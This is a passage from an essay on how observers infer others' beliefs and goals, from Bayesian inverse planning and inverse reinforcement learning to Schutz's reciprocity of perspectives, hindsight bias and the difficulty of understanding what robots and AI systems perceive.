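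A better model may be an experiment on infants. Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one group of 12-month-olds a ball travelling around an obstacle to its destination. Another group saw the ball take the same curved path with nothing in its way. Both groups then saw a scene with no obstacle. Infants from the first group were more surprised when the ball took the curved path than when it went straight, even though they had already seen the curved path many times. They seemed to expect the ball to take the shortest route available.

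Datteri thinks this experiment tests both halves of the intentional stance. His own distinction gives some reason to doubt this, because an infant could expect the ball to take the best route to a goal, as in Anderson's rational analysis, without attributing any beliefs to it. The infants also saw everything the ball would have needed to know. To find out whether infants distinguish the ball's knowledge from their own, researchers would have to put an obstacle where the infants could see it but an agent in the ball's position could not.

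In a 2020 paper that Datteri quotes, Thellman and Ziemke wrote that no research had yet tested how well people predict a robot's behaviour from assumptions about what it perceives. Datteri counts their study among the few that address the question.

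## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

An observer can usually find several combinations of beliefs and goals that would make an act rational. In *inverse planning*, the observer keeps all of them and assigns each a probability.

### Two doors

Suppose a conference serves tea behind one door and coffee behind another, and a guest takes the left door. To infer which drink she wants, the observer lists every combination of belief and goal she might have, and gives each a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before she moved. The observer then works out how likely she would be to go left under each combination, and updates by Bayes' rule:

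P(b, g | a) = P(a | b, g) × P(b, g) / P(a)

Here *b* is a belief, *g* is a goal and *a* is the act. P(b, g) is the prior, and P(a | b, g) is the chance that someone with that belief and goal would do *a*. Dividing by P(a) makes the results add up to 1.

The chance of the act depends on how reliably people do what serves their goals. A common assumption is the *softmax* rule:

P(a | b, g) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(a′))

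EU(a) is the expected value of act a, given the actor's own beliefs and goal, and the sum runs over all the acts the actor could choose. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) explain in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, an actor with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with an infinite α always picks the best act. If the drink the guest wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, an α of about 2.2 gives her a 90% chance of taking the door she thinks is right. Mistakes are rarer when the acts differ more in expected value. If the drink were worth 2, that chance would rise to nearly 99%.

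With the 90% figure, and an observer who starts out with no idea what she wants or believes, the calculation is:

| She wants | She believes the tea is | Prior | Chance that she goes left | Probability after she goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | On the left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Tea | On the right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | On the left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | On the right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

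The probability that she wants tea is still 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, but the observer has learned that her belief and her goal are probably linked. If she later mentions that she wanted tea, the observer can be 90% sure that she thought it was on the left.

Now suppose the observer knows that the tea is on the left and assumes that the guest knows it too. Only the two rows with that belief remain, and the probability of "wants tea" rises to 0.9. The guest has done nothing different, so the increase comes entirely from assuming that she shares the observer's knowledge. If the observer assigns probability *c* to her believing that the tea is on the left, the probability that she wants tea is 0.1 + 0.8*c*. If she actually thinks the coffee is on the left, the correct probability is 0.1, and the observer's 0.9 is badly wrong.

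Further observations may not correct this mistake. If she takes the left door three mornings in a row, with the same belief and goal each time, the observer who assumes shared knowledge becomes 99.9% sure that she wants tea, while the observer who is unsure of her belief stays at 50%. Seeing how she reacts to what she finds would help. If she opens the left door, sees the tea and leaves, she probably wanted coffee and was wrong about where it was.

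A person's belief or goal is easier to infer from their behaviour when the other is given. *MMToM-QA* (2024), which tests whether AI models can interpret what people do, uses questions of this kind. In some scenes, a person is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object they are supposedly looking for. The model has to infer that, if they do want it, they have a false belief about where it is. In others, a person has walked past a container, still hasn't found what they want and isn't going back to check, which suggests that they don't think the object is in there.

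Assuming that the actor knows the facts can also be useful, especially when the actor knows more than the observer. An observer who knows that the guest wants tea and has been to the venue before can learn from her choice that the tea is probably on the left. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies its calculations by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the world, so its program doesn't have to track them separately. The program lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, and each time the agent acts, the program multiplies the weight of each combination by the chance of that action given that combination.

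### Mazes and food trucks

The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum think people make inferences like these when they watch each other. Their *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) used an early version of the method to infer an agent's goal in a simple animated world and to predict what it would do when its surroundings changed. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) developed the idea with three experiments, in which people watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged what their goals were. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared these judgements with versions of the model that made different assumptions about what goals agents tend to have. They found quantitative support for the idea that people infer goals in a roughly rational way, at least in this simple setting. The paper deals only with goals and leaves beliefs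 for later work.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) added beliefs, so the model inferred what an agent thought as well as what it wanted. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also added what the agent could see, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their best-known scenes, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. He can see the near space when he sets out, but a building hides the far one. Participants see the whole scene from above and judge which food he likes and what he expected to find.

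Suppose the student walks past a Korean truck, looks around the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people would guess he was hoping for the Mexican truck, the third one that visits the campus. Inverse planning gives the same answer. Assume that all six rankings of the trucks are equally likely at first, and that he makes the choice that fits his ranking 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). He should walk on if Korean isn't his favourite, and go back if he prefers Korean to Lebanese. Only someone who likes Mexican best and Lebanese least should do both. The probability that Mexican food is his favourite therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.71, even though there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

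An observer who assumes that the student knew about the Lebanese truck all along learns nothing from his walk. If the student prefers Lebanese food, he was right to walk on and wrong to turn back, and if he prefers Korean, the reverse is true. Either way, the chance of his doing both is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so every ranking is as likely as before. Assuming shared knowledge made the observer at the doors overconfident, but here it makes a fairly informative walk look aimless.

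The model's answers closely matched people's judgements in two experiments. This is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show how often they are right, because an animated student has no real beliefs.

### Actors who are tempted or mistaken

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many mistakes follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model that allows only random errors will infer that they want to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore use a model in which the actor can have false beliefs and give in to temptation.

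One model of temptation divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives, they take the $100. Some people can predict this about themselves and avoid the temptation, while others can't.

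In one example, a person takes the long way round to a vegetarian cafe. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because they know they would go in. Or they may have set out for a noodle shop on the long route, not knowing it was closed. If they were confident that it was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles.

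Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words. The model's three leading kinds of explanation matched the participants', with false beliefs and simple preferences rated above avoiding temptation in both. Another of their experiments is less convincing. Fifty people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. The model gave this a probability of 0.59, whereas a model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues count the result as agreement, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The share of people who choose an answer also doesn't measure how confident they are in it.

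People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. Someone who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for a dry one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a method that accounts for such mistakes. A program first uses data from people doing tasks with known goals to work out which beliefs about the controls would make their actions sensible. It then uses these beliefs to infer their goals in new tasks.

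At the conference, this would mean watching the guest on a morning when she has said she wants tea. If she goes left, the observer's credence that she believes the tea is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If she goes left again the next day, when the observer doesn't know what she wants, the observer's credence that she wants tea is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, as long as she hasn't changed her mind about where the tea is.

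A single known task may not be enough to infer what someone believes about the controls when they could believe many different things. If they steer towards one target, the program can explain whatever they do by supposing that they think every action leads straight there. This explanation is much harder to sustain when they steer towards several targets, because the same beliefs have to explain all their attempts.

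Reddy and colleagues tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. By the program's estimate, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The program then replaced each action with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players landed successfully significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

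The inferred beliefs were clearly useful, but the players may not have held them. A slower game would also help someone who understands the gravity but reacts slowly. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to compute.

In a simulated test, they also tried a program that had to learn the goals and the beliefs about the controls at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method. We would expect this from the two-door example, since one act can fit several combinations of belief and goal equally well.

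### An actor whose rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how good the actor is at pursuing its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person's goals by a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each act in each situation. A *planner* turns these goals into behaviour, and includes all of the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

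Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if you choose a suitable planner. More observation cannot help, because they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Some of the explanations that fit are absurd. The person might want nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted. They might be perfectly rational, with the sole goal of doing exactly what they do. Or they might hate everything they do and choose it because they always pick the worst option.

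Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a programmer who has the behaviour can construct each absurd pair from it with very little extra code, so the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit.

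They suspect that a reasonable account of a person is more complicated. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. This is only a conjecture, but another part of the argument doesn't depend on it. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a reasonable account produces a description of a person who wants the opposite of everything they seem to want, and who always acts against their own wishes. This reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether people love or hate the things they pursue.

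One could avoid this problem by choosing a programming language in which the reasonable account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The exclusion seems fair, because anyone designing such a language would already need to know the right answer.

In the two-door example, uncertainty about the guest's rationality leads to the same formula as uncertainty about her belief. Suppose the observer knows that she believes the tea is on the left, but has a credence of only *r* that she is sensible. If she isn't, then 90% of the time she takes the door she thinks is wrong. When she goes left, the probability that she wants tea is 0.1 + 0.8*r*, which is again 0.5 when *r* is 0.5.

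Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models seem irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from the goals of their training, not because they pursue those goals badly. A false answer might therefore be a poor attempt to tell the truth or a good attempt to produce likely text, and an observer can't tell which from the answer alone.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) extend the problem to systems of every kind. They study when an observer can treat a system *as if* it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one. The observer knows what the system would do after any sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success. If no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once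 in that environment, the observer may treat it as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed.

This works for every system. If a system doesn't act at random, the observer can always imagine a world in which doing anything else would immediately and permanently ruin its chances. By this test, even Dennett's lectern is a rational agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, and they admit that their framework can't yet rank some attributions above others. Jonathan Bennett's rule that beliefs should unify otherwise unrelated episodes would presumably exclude the lectern, but the framework has nothing like it.

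The framework shows how an observer can misread an actor's beliefs. Suppose a system needs just one success. It has made an attempt with a 90% chance of succeeding, but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, it is now in room X, where pressing button A would bring another success. If it failed, it is in room Y, where only button B works. The system should press B, because it would gain nothing from a second success. An observer who sees this may conclude that the system believes it is in room Y, when it could be 90% sure that it is in room X.

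McGregor and colleagues consider only the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system. They leave to future work how these beliefs relate to the observer's own beliefs about the same environment.

### Further assumptions and their errors

People judge each other's goals and failings every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. In the door example, one such assumption is that hardly anyone tries to get the wrong drink. If the observer is 99% sure that the guest is sensible, the probability that the guest wants tea goes back up to 0.89.

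The observer could also ask her, but asking helps only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Her answer is behaviour too, and a thoroughly contrary guest who wants coffee will say "tea". The assumption is very safe for conference guests, but perhaps less safe for someone selling a car.

Assumptions can also come from past experience. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that explains new events by analogy with old ones whose reasons it has on record. In the paper's example, a customer at a petrol station runs from their car when a stranger approaches. The system has a record of an earlier customer who ran because their car had caught fire, so it infers that the new customer probably felt threatened too. It can reach this conclusion without any knowledge of carjacking, but it needs a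 suitable earlier case for comparison.

Researchers also try to make their assumptions about human behaviour more accurate. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes adding detail by hand, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation, from learning from data how goals and behaviour are linked. Neither is likely to make the assumptions exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error can do.

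Skalse and Abate (2024) study this question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when both functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and 0.5 when the functions are nearly unrelated.

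If the observer is wrong only about α, which measures how reliably the actor picks better acts, and has seen the actor's complete behaviour, the inferred goal still ranks everything correctly. But if the observer is wrong about what the actor's actions lead to, or about how steeply the actor discounts the future, Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error can leave the inferred goal at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. They also find that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred goal. Those small errors are hard to avoid when the observer sees only a sample of what the actor does.

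In an invented example, a woman enjoys pressing a button, and each press is worth 20 to her. The button turns on a red light 51% of the time and a blue light the rest of the time, and she doesn't care which. An observer who thinks the two colours are equally likely could infer that a red light is worth −1,980 to her and a blue light 2,020, because 0.5 × (−1,980) + 0.5 × 2,020 = 20. These values explain her behaviour perfectly. But at the real odds, they give each press an expected value of 0.51 × (−1,980) + 0.49 × 2,020 = −20, so an assistant that acted on them would take the button away from her.

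A sensible prior would make it very unlikely that she has such strong feelings about coloured lights. If the observer were wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, the feelings would have to be about ten times as strong to do the same harm. The proof therefore shows that a small error *can* be disastrous, but not that it usually is. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some goals in advance might help. The observer must then avoid ruling out the true one, which is probably much harder with an unfamiliar actor than with a person pressing a button.

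An observer can also be wrong about which options the actor was choosing between. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. For example, another village might have a harvest worth 100 but no rain ritual and no knowledge of cloud seeding. The observer still thinks that seeding costs 2 and raises the chance of rain from 0.30 to 0.33. If the observer assumes that the villagers know this too, their failure to seed will suggest that they value the harvest at less than about 67 rather than 100, since 0.03 × 67 is about 2, the cost of seeding.

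## Assuming that others see what we see

An observer who thinks the villagers don't value their harvest much, because they never seeded the clouds, has assumed that they know what the observer knows. People rarely notice themselves making this assumption. Schutz (1954), in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*, calls it the *reciprocity of perspectives*, and thinks it is part of everyday life and that people could hardly deal with each other without it. People take for granted that if they changed places with someone else, they would experience the same part of the world in much the same way, and that the differences between their lives don't matter for what they are doing.

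### Two people and a sofa

Schutz's 1953 essay divides this assumption into two idealisations. The first is that standpoints are interchangeable. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, the one at the bottom can't see the landing, but assumes that anyone at the top end would see what their partner sees. The second is that their differing interests don't matter for the purpose at hand. One may be a hired mover and the other moving in after a divorce, but both can ignore this while they get the sofa upstairs.

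Either idealisation can fail while the other holds. If the person at the top is very short-sighted, their partner would see the landing differently from the same spot. If both see well but only one cares about the wallpaper, they will disagree about whether the sofa fits.

In the same passage, Schutz says that each person knows only a part of the world, and that people who know the same part know it with differing degrees of clarity. So people assume a shared view while knowing that knowledge is unevenly spread. They manage largely by treating each other as types. Someone who posts a letter from New York to Chicago relies on postmen they will never meet, whose work they couldn't describe, and the letter will probably arrive. The sender needs to know only what postmen typically do, not how any particular postman sees the world.

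### The dispute with Parsons

On 13 April 1940, Schutz spoke at a Harvard seminar on rationality organised by the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the sociologist Talcott Parsons. *Rationality in the Social Sciences* (Staubmann and Lidz, 2018) recounts that Schumpeter had opened the seminar by arguing that social scientists can usually rely on the observer's rationality. An economist can compare what one more unit of a product would earn with what it would cost to find where a firm's profit is highest, even if the owner has never thought in those terms. But Schumpeter added that this model assumes an aim, which the economist has to understand.

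Another speaker, Rainer Schickele, held that an observer can judge whether an act is rational only if the observer and the actor use the same factual knowledge. By that rule, the observer would have to set aside any knowledge of cloud seeding before judging the villagers.

Schutz compared a city's resident with a cartographer who maps the city. The cartographer measures angles and distances between points. The resident starts from home, knows a few useful routes and avoids streets that are busy at that time of day. A cartographer who sees her take the longer of two streets may therefore think she has made a mistake. Schutz complained that social scientists often confuse these two kinds of knowledge. He also pointed out that scientists themselves rely on the resident's kind outside work.

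In his own theory, Parsons analysed action in terms of ends, means, conditions and norms. He and Schutz argued about it by letter from October 1940 to April 1941. In their published correspondence, *The Theory of Social Action* (Schutz and Parsons, 1978), Schutz praises Parsons's system but regrets that it leaves out the philosophical foundations of social science. Parsons replies that he left them out on purpose because he wanted a general scientific theory. Embree (2011), in *The Theory of Social Action*, describes the exchange as Schutz's unsuccessful attempt to communicate with Parsons.

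They were partly talking past each other, but they also disagreed about how to tell what someone is doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*, Schutz thought an observer can't properly understand the parts of an action without knowing the actor's overall project, which at first only the actor knows. Suppose a man takes a bag of flour down from a shelf. He may be baking, clearing out the cupboard or looking for a letter he hid behind the bag. Until the observer knows which, she can't tell whether he has finished or barely started.

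Schutz seems right about this. But Parsons could reply that a general theory doesn't have to reconstruct every plan, and Schutz partly agreed. He accepted statistical laws as intellectual shorthand for what many people do, as long as social scientists remember that those people have reasons for doing it.

Schutz's own method also simplifies heavily. He thinks social scientists should build model actors, which he calls puppets, with only the motives and knowledge that matter to the problem being studied. An economist might move a puppet producer from open competition into a cartel and compare its output in the two cases. To keep these models from being arbitrary, Schutz requires them to be logically consistent and to satisfy a *postulate of adequacy*, which says that if a real person acted as the model describes, the act would have to make sense in everyday terms to that person and to the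 people around them.

This is a fairly weak requirement. Boudon's statistical explanation of rain rituals could meet it even if no villager had reasoned that way. *The Problem of Subjectivity in Schutz and Parsons* goes further and argues that both men treated the actor's concrete point of view as irrelevant to their theories, though both insisted it mattered. The criticism seems a little harsh on Schutz, whose postulate at least rules out explanations that the people they describe could not understand.

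### Garfinkel's breaches

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel turned Schutz's ideas into a way of studying everyday life, which he called ethnomethodology. Sharrock (2004), in *What Garfinkel Makes of Schutz*, traces this debt and strengthens Schutz's claim. In his account, people normally expect others to experience things as they do, and also *require* it. If he is right, someone who doesn't share the common view should seem to be misbehaving, not just badly informed.

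Garfinkel had his students test this assumption by deliberately breaking it. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes a woman who tells a student in her car pool that she had a flat tyre the day before. When the student asks what she means by a flat tyre, she is briefly stunned, then answers with hostility that it is a crazy question. In another exercise, students behaved like lodgers in their own homes for between fifteen minutes and an hour. They were polite and formal, and spoke only when spoken to. Many families were bewildered or angry, and asked whether the student was ill or had been working too hard.

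In the flat tyre conversation, the student breaches the second idealisation by demanding more precision than the conversation needs, since both people know what a flat tyre is. The lodgers come closer to breaching the first, by treating a home they grew up in as a stranger would. In both cases, the other people looked for a motive or an illness, or took offence, rather than concluding that the student lacked some information.

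But the students were also being rude, and people may resent rudeness whatever they assume about perspectives. Garfinkel had no comparison group of students who were equally rude in some other way, and he relied on the students' own reports. He called the exercises demonstrations, not experiments. The exercises are good evidence that people treat a shared view as normal, but weaker evidence for why they get so upset when someone refuses to share it.

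Garfinkel also showed how hard people work to preserve the assumption. He invited ten undergraduates to try what he presented as a new kind of counselling. Each student described a problem and asked at least ten questions that a counsellor in another room could answer with "yes" or "no". The answers came from a table of random numbers. The students generally found them sensible, and when an answer contradicted an earlier one, they often looked for a point of view that would explain it, supposing that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had seen something they had missed.

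### Judging a decision after the result

Changing places with an actor helps an observer only if the observer can set aside what the actor doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Schutz's work, warns that economic decisions can look less than rational afterwards because the observer forgets how little information the actor had. Psychologists have measured how strong this tendency is.

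In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers nothing about how it ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. These are the average answers, rounded:

| Outcome | Readers told nothing | Readers told that this outcome happened |
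|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whatever Fischhoff told people had happened, they thought it had been more likely, by about 18 percentage points on average.

An observer who learns that an event happened can be right to raise their estimate of how likely it was. Suppose they thought the chance was either 20% or 60%, both equally plausible, which gives an overall estimate of 40%. Once they learn that the event happened, the 60% figure becomes three times as credible as the 20% figure, so their estimate should rise to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. But someone who didn't know the outcome should still have said 40%.

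In later experiments, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people who didn't know it would. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. This *hindsight bias* has replicated well. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of these experiments with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) had earlier analyzed 95 studies and found an average of 0.39.

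Whether this bias changes the verdict depends on how close the decision was. The readers told of a British victory moved about 35% of the way from the uninformed estimate to certainty. Suppose an investigator of the mine rescue does the same after learning that the miners were in shaft A. If the rescuers' evidence supported a probability of 0.5 that the miners were there, the investigator will put it at about 0.68. This is well below the 0.9 at which blocking A becomes the best choice, so the investigator will still approve of blocking neither shaft. But if the evidence supported 0.85, the investigator will put it slightly above 0.9 and think the rescuers should have blocked A.

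Observers can also judge a decision unfairly without changing their estimates of any probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students how good various decisions were. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In some descriptions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

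If we count only years of life, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 without it. The patient's death doesn't change this calculation, and the students understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. They still rated decisions as better when the outcome was good. Across five studies, a good outcome also led people to rate the decision maker as more competent and to be more willing to let that person decide for them. When Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes should count, students generally said they shouldn't.

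In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these studies with 692 people and found an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the original. The original had only 20 participants, so its estimate was very uncertain, and the true effect may well be substantial.

*Outcome bias* differs from hindsight bias because the students were given the 8% figure. They could agree with the physician about every probability and still mark the decision down. In effect, they let the fact-relative standard influence a judgement they thought should depend only on what the physician knew.

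### The curse of knowledge

Even when no outcome is involved, observers find it hard to ignore what they know, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in the room, and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. The students then gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

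Vicki doesn't know that the violin has been moved, so it should make no difference whether the students know where it went. Students who knew only that Denise had moved it to another container estimated the chance that Vicki would look in the blue one at about 71%, and in the red one at about 23%. Students who knew that it was in the red container estimated about 59% for blue and about 34% for red. The red container now stood where the blue one had been, so Vicki might have gone there out of habit. When Denise had instead put the violin in a container that Vicki had no particular reason to open, knowing this made little difference. People's knowledge seems to bias them more when they can find an excuse for the actor to behave as if she shared it.

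The figure for red changed about as much as it would if students had mixed one part of their own knowledge with six parts of the answer they would otherwise have given. Most of them could clearly distinguish Vicki's belief from their own. The effect may be even smaller. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with the same kind of task and estimated that the true effect is less than half the size Birch and Bloom reported.

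This is only partly reassuring, because the story tells the students what Vicki saw and that she was out of the room. Outside the laboratory, observers often have to work out that an actor missed something, as with the guest at the two doors. An adult who would do very well at Vicki's task may not think to ask whether a colleague received yesterday's email.

### The photocopier and its users

So far the actors have been people, and the observers could at least imagine being in their position. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied a case in which neither party could imagine being in the other's position. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes how she filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with the help of a computer program. The program displayed questions about the job, followed by instructions, and was designed to infer how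 far the users had got.

It could do this only from actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button. It couldn't detect what the users said, or that they were looking at the wrong part. Suchman therefore wrote her transcripts in columns that separated what the machine could detect of the users' behavior from what it couldn't, and what the machine displayed from the designers' reasons for displaying it.

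In one exchange, two people wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They followed the program's instructions to first copy the pages onto loose sheets, which the machine could then handle automatically. Afterward, the display still described copying a bound document. One of them pointed out that they had already done that, and she suggested going back to the start and changing their answer about whether the original was bound. Her partner agreed.

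| Step | What the users had in mind | What the machine could register |
|---|---|---|
| They finish the loose copies | The bound part of the job is over | They have made some copies |
| They read the display | The machine still thinks they have a bound document | Nothing |
| They change "bound" to "not bound" | The pages they now have are loose | The answer about the original has changed |

The users answered the question sensibly as they understood it, because the pages they now wanted to copy were loose. But the designers had meant the question to describe the whole job, which began with a bound document. The program could not distinguish users who had reached the second stage of one job from users who were correcting a mistake or describing a new job. The users thought the display was about the papers in front of them, when it reflected only the answers and button presses the machine had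 received.

Both of Schutz's idealisations failed here. The users assumed the machine had access to the same situation they did, and that its question served their purpose at that moment. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, but would have had a good chance of noticing it when one of the users said they had already done the bound part.

Newer systems can respond to what people say, so a program like the one Suchman studied would now have much more information about its user. But users and systems still have access to different information. Someone who asks an AI model to fix "the error on my screen" may forget that the model has received only the typed request. The model may then give a plausible answer about some common error, and the user, like Garfinkel's students, may supply the missing point of view by taking the answer as a sign that the model saw the screen.

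### What a robot can perceive

Robots make the problem more obvious because they share rooms with people and often have eyes. A robot's eyes may be decorative, while the sensor that detects obstacles is in its base. It may register objects behind it but miss a glass door. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke argue that people need to know what a robot believes about its surroundings to interact with it, and that this is hard to infer because robots perceive the world so differently from people. When a person is facing a cup, an observer can usually assume that the person has seen it. The same inference is much less safe with a robot, and a humanlike appearance may make people too confident in it.

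Thellman and Ziemke tested this with 155 participants in *Do You See What I See?* (2020), using an adapted false-belief task in which participants had to work out what a robot could perceive in order to predict what it would do. Participants found this difficult when the robot's abilities might differ greatly from a human's. They got better after watching the robot interact with its surroundings, but telling them about its abilities did not seem to help them much.

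The last result is surprising because a correct description should settle what the robot can perceive. People may have understood the description but gone back to imagining human eyes when they had to make a prediction. That would resemble the curse of knowledge, except that the observers would be attributing their own senses to the robot instead of their own knowledge. The study can't show how common this is with other robots, but it suggests that a warning in the manual may be a poor substitute for watching the robot.

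### Whether either idealisation can hold with an AI system

Exchanging standpoints with a language model is in one respect easier than with a person. An observer with full access to a model's input can read every word of it, while nobody can read everything that led a colleague to a decision. Suchman did something similar when she listed the few actions that the photocopier could register. An observer who reads the input can at least avoid expecting the model to respond to things it never received.

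Schutz's first idealisation requires more than the same input, though. The person who changes places must also experience things in much the same way, and two readers of the same page can form very different views of it. An observer can draw on their own experience of reading, seeing and moving about to understand another human being, but they may know exactly what input an AI system received and still not know which parts of it will affect what the system does.

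Phenomenologists, the philosophers who study how the world appears in experience, have mostly doubted that machines can meet such conditions. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people find some facts relevant and ignore others because they have bodies, needs and a situation that matters to them. A computer has none of these, so its programmers would have to specify in advance what is relevant. This now looks wrong as a prediction about performance, since language models cope with many everyday questions whose relevant facts nobody listed for them. But a system can pick out what people usually find relevant without having anything at stake itself, so Dreyfus's argument still gives some reason to doubt the second idealisation, which concerns interests.

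In *Understanding Sophia?* (2022), named after a humanlike robot, Thomas Fuchs makes the related argument that understanding others depends on implicitly assuming that they have experiences. When people seem to understand an artificial agent, he thinks, they are only treating it *as if* it had them. Schutz would probably have sympathised, since he traces our experience of other minds to the fact that human beings are "born of mothers and not concocted in retorts". He also sharply separates the social world, which has meaning for the people in it, from the natural world, which has none for its molecules and electrons.

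In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Don Ihde, a phenomenologist of technology, describes how people sometimes relate to a device as a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than a person or an animal. People can play against a computer and respond to its moves without believing that anybody is there. Ihde is describing how people experience technology, so his account doesn't contradict Fuchs's claim that the machine itself experiences nothing.

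Schutz's account of the postman may offer better support for extending reciprocity to machines. If people can rely on a stranger by knowing only what such strangers typically do, they don't always need a shared inner life. The second idealisation could then hold with an AI system for a narrow purpose. For example, a traveller can use a translation program to order lunch whether or not the two care about the same things.

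The comparison works less well when the task is open-ended. The sender of the letter can rely on the postman because the job is familiar and because postmen, being human, are unlikely to do anything very strange if something goes wrong. A postman who finds the street flooded will probably not throw the letters in the water and report them delivered. He and the sender share many interests that neither has had to mention. When someone asks an AI system to "tidy up" a folder, they may be relying on just as many unstated interests, such as keeping the only copy of a contract.

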